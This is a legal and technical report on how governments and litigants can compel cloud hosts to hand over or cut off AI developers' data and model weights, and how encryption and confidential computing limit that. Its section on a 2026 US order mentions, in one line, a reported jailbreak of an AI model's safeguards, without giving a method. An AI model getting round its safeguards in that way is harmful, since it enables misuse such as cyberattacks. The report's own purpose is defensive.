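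The shield failed in court, but the police had apparently still not received the data more than two years after the original order. OVHcloud has reasons to keep resisting that an American provider would not have in Case A. Its home government opposes disclosure, its managers could face prosecution in France, and it markets itself as a safe alternative to American clouds. In the Chinese banks case, the companies' home government also objected, but the American court pressured the banks with daily fines.

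The order sought account details, which are less valuable than weights but harder to protect, because a host must be able to read customers' names and login records to run its business. But the judge's reasoning could also support an order to produce a customer's weights. OVHcloud's public cloud obtained its SecNumCloud qualification within two months of the charges being announced. Its French customers may be well protected from American law but still have to worry about other countries where OVHcloud does business.

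### The United Kingdom's notices to Apple

The British government asked Apple to change its product so that it could comply with later demands for data. Apple's Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for its iCloud storage service, creates and keeps encryption keys on customers' devices. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, explains that Apple cannot read the protected files even when it receives a lawful request.

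In January 2025, the Home Office served Apple with a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act. Such a notice requires a company to maintain the ability to hand over data when officials later obtain a warrant, but does not itself order the company to hand over anyone's data. The notices are secret, and recipients may not disclose them, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*. The public learned of this one through a leak to the *Washington Post*.

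In February 2025, Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in the United Kingdom rather than build a way around the encryption, and told existing British users that they would have to turn it off. It also challenged the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The government argued that even confirming the case existed would harm national security. The tribunal disagreed and published the basic details, according to *Julian Milford KC and Raphael Hogarth act for Apple* (2025), by 11KBW, a barristers' chambers that represented Apple.

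The first notice would have given Apple the capability to access the messages and metadata of iCloud customers anywhere in the world, according to a court filing reported in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*. A French customer could have lost protection because of a British order to an American company. The American government objected, and in August 2025 it announced that the United Kingdom had agreed to drop the demand.

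The dispute continued after the agreement. The Home Office issued a second notice later in 2025, reportedly limited to British users. EFF (2025), an American digital-rights group, argued that the narrower scope did not make the notice any better. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first case, but Apple filed another complaint against the new notice in July 2026, according to CyberInsider. Liberty (2026), a British civil-liberties group with its own challenge to these powers, had been officially notified of Apple's complaint by 4 August. At that point, the case was still at an early stage and Apple had not restored the feature in the United Kingdom.

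Apple protected its customers elsewhere, but the government got much of what it wanted in Britain. When a British user turns the feature off, Apple again holds the keys to most of their iCloud data, including device backups. An official with a warrant can then ask Apple for readable files. Apple never had to build a backdoor, and no public record shows how often officials have used this access.

A similar notice to a cloud company could affect AI developers. Under the Act, a notice can require a company to remove encryption that the company or someone acting on its behalf applied. A developer that uses its host's encryption service might therefore lose protection if the host redesigned or withdrew the service. If the developer encrypts the weights with its own software before uploading them, the host could not remove that encryption. Apple's response shows that a provider may close a service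 rather than weaken it, as the encrypted email company Lavabit did in 2013. A developer would then need to find somewhere else to run its model at short notice.

The diplomatic outcome offers private developers only limited reassurance. The United States intervened for a large American company and for American users whose data was at risk. France might do the same for a leading AI laboratory, but a small developer could not expect a foreign ministry to take up its case.

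### The court orders for ChatGPT's logs

Private litigants can also override a company's promises about data. In December 2023, the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs to see how often the chatbot reproduced their articles. OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days after the user deleted it.

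On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI argued that the order would break its commitments to users. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. OpenAI's published policy already made an exception for legal obligations, as cloud contracts do for government demands.

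The duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved under the order. By then the parties were arguing over which conversations the publishers' lawyers should receive. The publishers had originally asked for 120 million, and OpenAI had offered a random sample of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations, saying that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the entire sample after removing information that could identify users. Stein upheld that decision in January 2026. He reasoned in part that users had voluntarily given their messages to OpenAI, unlike people whose calls the government secretly records.

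The preservation order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, or business customers whose agreements provided for zero data retention. OpenAI did not store the prompts and answers of zero-retention customers, so it had no logs of them to preserve. That arrangement worked better than a promise to delete data later.

A developer that leaves a host might rely on a contract clause requiring the host to delete every copy of the weights, but a court could order the host to keep one. Any copy left behind would be safer if it were encrypted with a key that only the developer held.

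In other ways, the case is a poor comparison for a demand made to a hosting provider. OpenAI was the defendant, and the logs came from its own service. A private litigant who wanted weights would also normally have to demand them from the developer, not the host.

In the same lawsuit, OpenAI let the publishers' experts search its training data on machines it controlled instead of giving them copies. This is a better way to handle such requests, and a provider in Case A could cite it when proposing that an expert compare the two models in Frankfurt.

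### Two orders that cut off access

Governments can also use their power over a provider to stop a service. In February 2025, the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), over the court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Khan then lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider.

Microsoft's role is still disputed. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company had not stopped or suspended services to the ICC, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Microsoft also told the British Parliament that the decision to disconnect Khan was the ICC's. Chavez reports that the company later corrected this testimony as inaccurate, after reporting indicated that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose the service entirely. If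 that account is right, Microsoft's statement that it never suspended the court's service could be literally true but omit the threat that led to his disconnection.

The second case is the US Commerce Department's June 2026 order on foreign access, which led Anthropic to disable Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order has since been reversed. Officials feared that someone could use a reported jailbreak, or way around Fable's safeguards, for cyberattacks. Anthropic called the flaw narrow and fixable. Chavez describes the order as the first use of export controls to withdraw a working AI model from the market. In *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres*, Hogg (2026) wrote that Washington had switched off a model in three days and that Canadian provinces hoping to attract data centres now had to treat such a shutdown as an investment risk.

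Neither order gave the US government any data. But a developer could lose its model in a cutoff if its only copy of the weights were in the account the provider had to close. Keeping an encrypted copy with a provider in another country would reduce that risk, though the developer would also need processors there to run the model. Each extra copy gives governments another place to serve an order, so the backup should be unreadable to its host.

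### How much the silence about weights proves

These disputes do not rule out government requests to host providers for weights. The public learned about the SWIFT programme from a newspaper almost five years after it began, and about the first notice to Apple from a leak. The Microsoft and OVHcloud cases became known because the companies fought in court. If a provider quietly complied with a warrant for a weights file that came with a gag order, there might be no leak and no published ruling.

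A simple calculation shows how little an absence of known cases would prove. Suppose that each secret demand for weights has a 10% chance of becoming public, independently of the others. The chance that five such demands would all stay secret is:

$$(1 - 0.1)^5 \approx 0.59$$

Under this assumption, if five demands had been made, it would still be more likely than not that nobody outside knew of any. The 10% figure is only an illustration, and the true chance of a demand becoming known could be much lower for classified intelligence demands.

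There are also good reasons to expect few demands. Investigators seldom need a weights file as evidence, and Microsoft's reports show hardly any disclosures of enterprise content from Azure. Fekete and Salloum wrote in October 2025 that there were no documented cases of foreign governments obtaining Canadian enterprises' data from cloud services. Valuable unpublished models are also few and recent, and many belong to American companies that the US government can approach directly. Chavez notes that the Trump administration introduced voluntary reviews of AI models in June 2026. That kind of access gives the US government less need to go through a host.

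A foreign laboratory's unpublished model is the most plausible target of a government demand. The US government might want to test the model's abilities or find out whether its developer had copied an American model. If the laboratory refused to cooperate, an American host would be an obvious place to ask. Such demands have probably been rare so far, but they could become more common as models grow more capable and companies accuse one another of copying. A developer deciding where to keep its weights should therefore give more attention to what its host can read than to the lack of well-known cases.

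### Disputes and outcomes

| Dispute | Demand | Shield | Outcome | Did data move? | Similarity to a demand for weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT, 2001–2010 | US Treasury subpoenas for bulk payment messages | European data protection law, then relocation and a treaty | SWIFT complied; later requests needed Europol's approval | Yes | Moderate: a backup copy in the US gave the Treasury access |
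| Microsoft Ireland, 2013–2018 | US warrant for emails in Dublin | Location, and limits on the reach of US law | Microsoft won on appeal; Congress changed the law | Probably, after a new warrant | High: US provider, customer content and servers in Europe |
| OVHcloud, since 2024 | Canadian order for account data in three countries | Separate companies, French blocking law and treaty route | Court upheld the order; both companies face charges | Apparently not by July 2026 | Moderate: foreign host, but no customer files |
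| Apple, since 2025 | UK notices requiring access to encrypted iCloud data | Keys held on customers' devices | Apple withdrew the feature in the UK; second complaint pending | Unknown, but warrants can now obtain more data | High for hosts that encrypt customers' files |
| OpenAI logs, 2025–2026 | Publishers' request for ChatGPT conversations | Deletion promises and privacy objections | Courts ordered OpenAI to keep logs and produce 20 million conversations | Court ordered production | Low: civil case against the company that held the data |
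| ICC prosecutor, 2025 | US sanctions on Karim Khan | Microsoft's service agreement with the court | Khan lost his email account | No | Low: cutoff only |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | US order to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models | None that could override export controls | Anthropic disabled the models for everyone; order later reversed | No | Low: concerned use of the models, not copies of the weights |

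## Encryption and who holds the keys

If a developer encrypts its weights before uploading them and keeps the key, the provider can give the government only an unreadable copy, even under a valid warrant.

### What an order for an encrypted file produces

Encryption software uses a key, which is a secret number, to turn the weights into bytes that look random. AES-256, a common standard for stored files, has a 256-bit key. An investigator without the key would have to guess it, and would on average need half of the 2²⁵⁶ possible attempts. A machine that tested a billion billion keys per second would take:

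$$\frac{2^{255}}{10^{18}\ \text{per second}} \approx 5.8 \times 10^{58}\ \text{seconds} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{51}\ \text{years}$$

In practice, attackers look for a copy of the key or a mistake in the software instead.

The order remains valid even if the weights are encrypted, and the provider must still produce the scrambled file. Chavez notes that encryption generally leaves metadata readable, such as the account holder's name and login times. Under the control test, though, the provider controls only the scrambled version of the weights.

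The government can keep its copy in case the key turns up later. A developer that carelessly discards an old laptop with the key on it could expose a file that its provider handed over years before. On the other hand, destroying every copy of the key makes every copy of the file useless, including backups and anything the provider preserved for a prosecutor. A contract cannot guarantee deletion as reliably. (A developer that destroyed its key after learning of an investigation might be obstructing justice.)

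### Three ways to keep the key

Cloud services usually encrypt a file with one key and then encrypt that key with another, called the master key. Anyone who can use the master key can read the file.

With provider-managed keys, often the default, the provider creates the master key, stores it and uses it whenever the customer opens a file. This protects the weights if someone steals a disk, but not if the provider receives a legal order for them, because it can decrypt the file and hand it over.

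With customer-managed keys, the developer creates the master key, decides which accounts may use it and can disable it, but the key stays in the provider's own system. Providers often keep these keys in tamper-resistant hardware that never reveals them, so a provider may truthfully say that its staff cannot extract the key. A court could still order the provider to have the system decrypt the weights file without releasing the key. The result would depend on whether the provider can override the developer's permissions.

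Customer-held keys stay outside the provider's system. In the strictest version, the developer encrypts the file on its own machines and never gives the provider the key. In a more convenient version, the provider's service asks the developer's key server for permission each time it reads the file. The developer can refuse requests and keep a record of them, but after each approval the provider briefly has readable data, and an order could require the provider to save a copy then.

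| Arrangement | What the provider has | What an order could require |
|---|---|---|
| Provider-managed keys | File and usable key | Decrypt the weights and produce them |
| Customer-managed keys in the provider's system | File and the system that uses the key | Override the permissions, if possible, and decrypt |
| External key server | File, and readable data after each approval | Copy the weights the next time the developer approves a request |
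| Encryption before upload | Scrambled file only | Produce the scrambled file |

A government that cannot get the key from the provider can still seek it from whoever holds it. If the French developer in Case A keeps the key in Paris, American prosecutors must ask the developer or the French authorities. The developer then learns of the demand and can contest it, which no contract with the provider can guarantee. The developer would lose this advantage if it gave the key to a French company with an American parent, because an American court could order the parent to obtain it. If the American developer in Case C keeps its key at home, the Gulf state's police can get only an unreadable file from the provider, although American courts can still order the developer to produce the weights.

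### What European regulators accept

In its Recommendations 01/2020, the EDPB (2021) considered seven examples of sending personal data to countries whose authorities may have excessive powers. The first is a company that stores data with a foreign host, for instance as a backup. The EDPB accepts encryption as an effective safeguard if it meets these conditions:

- The company encrypts the data before sending it.
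- The method can withstand the recipient country's authorities, given their resources, for as long as the data must stay confidential.
- The software is correct, well maintained and free of known flaws.
- The company manages the keys reliably. Only the company holds them, or someone it trusts in the European Economic Area or a country with equivalent protection.

Doctolib, which left its keys with a French third party, used an arrangement of this kind.

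In the sixth example, the cloud provider needs readable data, and the EDPB could not think of an effective technical measure for this case. Encrypting the data in storage and in transit is not enough if the provider has the keys. The EDPB also warned that section 702 may require an American company to hand over keys along with data. These recommendations cover only personal data, but the technical reasoning applies to any weights file.

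The EDPB accepted that a company can process data without trusting any one host by splitting it between independent processors in different countries, so that none can reconstruct it. This holds only if the countries' authorities do not work together and none can reach all the pieces. A developer might similarly run the first half of a model's layers with one host and the rest with another. Neither host would have the whole model, though each would have a valuable part of it, and the extra network traffic would slow every answer. The split would achieve little if both hosts had American parent companies, because the US government could serve orders on both.

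### Why a running model needs more than a key

A model in use cannot stay encrypted the way a backup can. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) explains that a GPU, the kind of processor that runs most large models, needs readable weights in its memory. On an ordinary server, the provider's administrators can read that memory, so a developer that decrypts its weights there gives the provider a readable copy, no matter where it keeps the key.

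Confidential computing tries to solve this by letting the processor read the weights while keeping the machine's operator out. NVIDIA first offered it for GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The GPU cannot do this alone. It works with a confidential virtual machine, a section of the server that the main processor isolates from the provider's software, using technology from Intel or AMD. A developer would start a model like this:

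1. **Measured start-up.** The GPU checks that NVIDIA has signed its internal software before running it. The hardware also records measurements, which are digital fingerprints of the software that has loaded. The main processor does the same for the virtual machine.
2. **Remote attestation.** Each processor signs a report of its measurements. The GPU's signing key derives from a secret that the manufacturer burned into the chip. The developer checks that the signatures lead back to the manufacturers and that the fingerprints match the software it expects.
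3. **Key release.** If the reports are correct, the developer's key server sends the decryption key to the virtual machine over an encrypted connection. If the provider has altered the measured software, the reports change and the server should refuse.
4. **Loading.** The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory. It encrypts them again for the journey to the GPU, because the provider could otherwise read them from the connection between the two.
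5. **Protected memory.** The GPU decrypts the weights and runs the model. The main processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, while a hardware firewall keeps the provider's software out of the protected part of the GPU's memory.

*NVIDIA Releases Zero-Trust AI Factory Reference Architecture* (2026) describes an open design that uses this sequence to run proprietary models on other companies' machines. The developer should write its own software to run inside the virtual machine. With a managed AI service, the provider may have written that software, and a correct report would confirm only that the provider's program was running. The developer must also turn off any remote login that would let the provider's engineers into the virtual machine.

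Accounts differ on whether the weights are encrypted in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, say they are, whereas Gu and colleagues say they are readable there. Newer hardware may partly explain the difference, since according to NVIDIA's release notes for one Blackwell mode, the GPU encrypts traffic between itself and external memory chips. On the H100, the weights' safety in GPU memory depends on the firewall and on how hard it is to open the chip.

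Confidential computing may take a host outside the EDPB's sixth example, because the provider no longer needs to read the data. The EDPB said future technology might achieve this but set no standard for deciding when a product has done so.

### What the protection costs in speed

Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that H100 GPUs produced 4–8% less text with the protection on, with smaller losses for larger batches. Asad and Grunseid tested the newer B200 by running the same work on the same server with the protection on and off.

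| Work on B200 GPUs | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Serving a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Serving the same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Serving it on eight GPUs with short answers | About 14% |
| Serving a smaller model on one GPU with unmodified software | 35–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The calculations run at almost full speed. The delays come from encrypting traffic between GPUs and from sending instructions to the GPU, each of which takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one simulation, a step that normally took 2.6 milliseconds took 6.4 with the protection on, because the program sent about 181 separate instructions. When the program recorded the instructions in advance and sent them together, the protection added only 4% to the running time.

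Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology. Their best results are close to the 98% of normal performance reported in NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, but NVIDIA has an interest too. The researchers' 35–39% figure is useful because a vendor would have little reason to exaggerate it, and because a developer might get that result without adjusting its software.

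The encrypted connection carries about 10 gigabytes per second to each GPU, so a one-terabyte model divided among eight GPUs could load in about 13 seconds if storage kept up. A developer that spends €5 million a year on hosting would pay roughly €150,000 more to make up for a 3% slowdown, which is about 0.15% of the cost of training a €100 million model.

### Whether it is ready for large-scale training

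Chavez wrote in July 2026 that confidential computing was closing the gap for inference but was not yet a complete answer, especially for large-scale training. The largest training runs use many thousands of GPUs, which constantly exchange data across many servers. Fast clusters let a GPU send data straight to the network, but Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode blocks this, so the data must go through the main processor at each end. They did not measure training across several servers, so their figure of 10–13% is probably a minimum for a large run. A standard for connecting devices securely could remove the detour, but their system did not yet have the necessary hardware and driver support.

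Even a deployed model can be too large for a single server. A server with eight B200s has about 1,464 gigabytes of usable memory, which is enough for A.X K1 at 16-bit precision (at least 1,038 gigabytes) but not for Kimi K3's published file (1,560 gigabytes). On the older H100 and H200, NVIDIA offers a mode that protects eight GPUs together but leaves the links between them unencrypted to save time. This makes the links easier to attack for a provider with physical access to them.

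NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to VentureBeat. NVIDIA also markets Confidential Bare Metal to companies that build the most advanced models, according to its *Confidential AI Solutions*. One Vera Rubin rack could serve very large models, but training a leading model would still require many racks and a protected network between them. For now, a developer can reduce its exposure by training on machines that it controls or that are in its home country, and sending only encrypted, finished weights to foreign hosts.

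### Physical access and undiscovered flaws

A host provider owns the building, so it has more time and better access than most attackers. Confidential computing protects against many of the things a provider could do, such as changing the server's software or recording the traffic between processors. But Gu and colleagues explain that its designers excluded sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening a chip to read signals inside it, which are difficult and may destroy the chip. Other physical attacks are cheaper. In October 2025, university researchers disclosed TEE.fail, which let someone with physical access to a server recover secret keys from machines with current Intel and AMD protection, including keys used for attestation. Someone with a genuine attestation key could forge a report that looks correct and cause the developer's server to release the decryption key.

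The technology can also contain ordinary security flaws. Gu and colleagues list a dozen recent studies that found weaknesses in the Intel and AMD parts of the system, and a flaw in those parts also undermines the GPU's protection. The manufacturers have to keep issuing fixes. Outsiders cannot easily check NVIDIA's part because most of it is secret. Gu and colleagues had to infer how it worked from patents and intercepted messages, and they reported the problems they found to NVIDIA.

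These weaknesses help an intelligence agency more than a prosecutor. A judge would probably hesitate to order a cloud company to tamper with its customer's hardware, especially if the attempt might destroy the evidence. An agency willing to risk a few processors could work in secret with a cooperative host. In Case C, the Gulf state could send its own specialists to the data centre. If they switched off the machines and seized them, they would lose the readable weights in memory and have only the encrypted disk.

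### The order for Lavabit's keys

The best-known American dispute over a provider's keys involved Lavabit, a small email company run by Ladar Levison. Lavabit encrypted paying customers' stored messages so that, in theory, only those customers could read them. It also encrypted traffic between customers and its servers, and it held the keys for that traffic. According to the Fourth Circuit's *In re Under Seal* (2014), the FBI obtained an order in June 2013 to collect one user's metadata as it arrived, and the order required Lavabit to give all the "technical assistance" needed.

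Levison said he did not want to defeat his own system. In July he offered to collect the data himself for $2,000 and deliver it after 60 days or when his schedule allowed. The government wanted the data immediately and obtained a warrant for the encryption keys. When a judge ordered Levison to hand them over, he supplied an 11-page printout of mostly illegible characters in 4-point type. The judge imposed a penalty of $5,000 a day. Levison produced usable keys two days later and closed the company.

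Lavabit used the same encryption keys for all of its 400,000 or more users, so the keys could have exposed every one of them. The district judge still considered the warrant narrow because the government was entitled to only one user's data. A developer has reason to avoid a host that protects many customers with one key, because an investigation of another customer could expose the developer's weights.

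The appeals court upheld the penalty in April 2014, but Lavabit is a weaker precedent than it appears. Homan's case summary for the University of Michigan explains that Levison's one-sentence objection in the lower court did not preserve his main argument for appeal. Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Upholds Contempt Against Lavabit* points out that the court never decided whether the government may demand such keys. Lavabit also had the keys, whereas a provider whose customer encrypted the weights before uploading them has none to surrender.

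### Orders to help

A government may instead order a provider to help obtain the key or the readable weights. Section 702 directives can require all the assistance an agency needs, and the order to Lavabit had similar wording. In 2016, American judges disagreed about whether an older law could force Apple to help unlock iPhones. A government can also press a company to withdraw encryption from future customers, as the British notices to Apple show.

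The US CLOUD Act bars agreements with foreign governments from requiring that providers be able to decrypt data. A 1994 US wiretap law similarly excuses telephone carriers from decrypting a customer's messages unless the carrier supplied the encryption and can undo it. Neither rule settles what a court or agency could demand from a cloud host, but both suggest that Congress has not generally required companies to keep customers' data readable.

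The host's options depend on the design. With an external key server, the host might only have to save the readable file after the next approval. With confidential computing, the host would have to change the software that the developer checks, and attestation should expose the change.

The government might then approach the chipmakers. Developers trust attestation because NVIDIA, Intel and AMD vouch for their chips, and all three are American. A chipmaker could sign altered internal software or certify a fake device. No public case shows a court ordering this, and a chipmaker would have strong reason to resist, because its customers worldwide would stop trusting its products. A developer can refuse unfamiliar software versions, but it would struggle to detect a fake device with a genuine certificate. Attestation therefore requires the developer to trust the chipmakers instead of the host,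 and the same government may have authority over both.

### Whether a provider may lock itself out

The German Interior Ministry also asked the University of Cologne whether an American provider could avoid its duties by making its customers' data unreadable to itself. According to the opinion, this would probably let the provider avoid the disclosure duty itself. The Stored Communications Act neither requires nor forbids any form of encryption, and a provider that cannot decrypt data probably lacks possession, custody or control of it.

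The opinion then warns that the provider might break a different duty, because American procedure requires parties to keep evidence they know may be relevant to a legal dispute. Courts can punish those who destroy it. The opinion suggests that a provider that regularly receives government demands might have to keep data available for them. Section 2703(f) also lets officials order a provider to preserve particular data. A provider that had locked itself out could face fines or criminal penalties.

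This warning is reasonable in some situations. If a provider received a warrant for weights and then deleted its only copy of the key, a judge could treat the deletion as obstruction. American courts are unsympathetic to people who deliberately make themselves unable to obey an order.

The argument based on the duty to keep evidence is much less convincing when the customer held the key from the start. The provider can preserve the encrypted file as received, so it destroys nothing, and the duty does not normally require anyone to create a readable version they never had. The ruling that the opinion cites concerns a party with notice that evidence is relevant to litigation, whereas a cloud host is usually an outsider to its customer's dispute. The opinion itself says that nobody can conclusively determine whether providers have a general duty to store data. datenrecht's summary is more pessimistic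 and says that technical separation offers hardly any reliable protection, but it does not clearly distinguish a provider that must produce the file from one that risks a penalty because it cannot.

Even if a court punished the provider, the developer's stored weights would stay unreadable. The penalty might persuade the provider to stop offering customer-held keys, but the developer could move its weights before the option ended.

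The argument that a provider cannot produce what it never held is weaker for a running model, because the readable weights are inside the provider's machine, even if its staff have no ordinary way to extract them. A prosecutor could argue that a company controls anything in its hardware that it could obtain with enough effort. The provider would answer that breaking into a customer's protected memory is an attack on its own product. No American court appears to have decided between these arguments.
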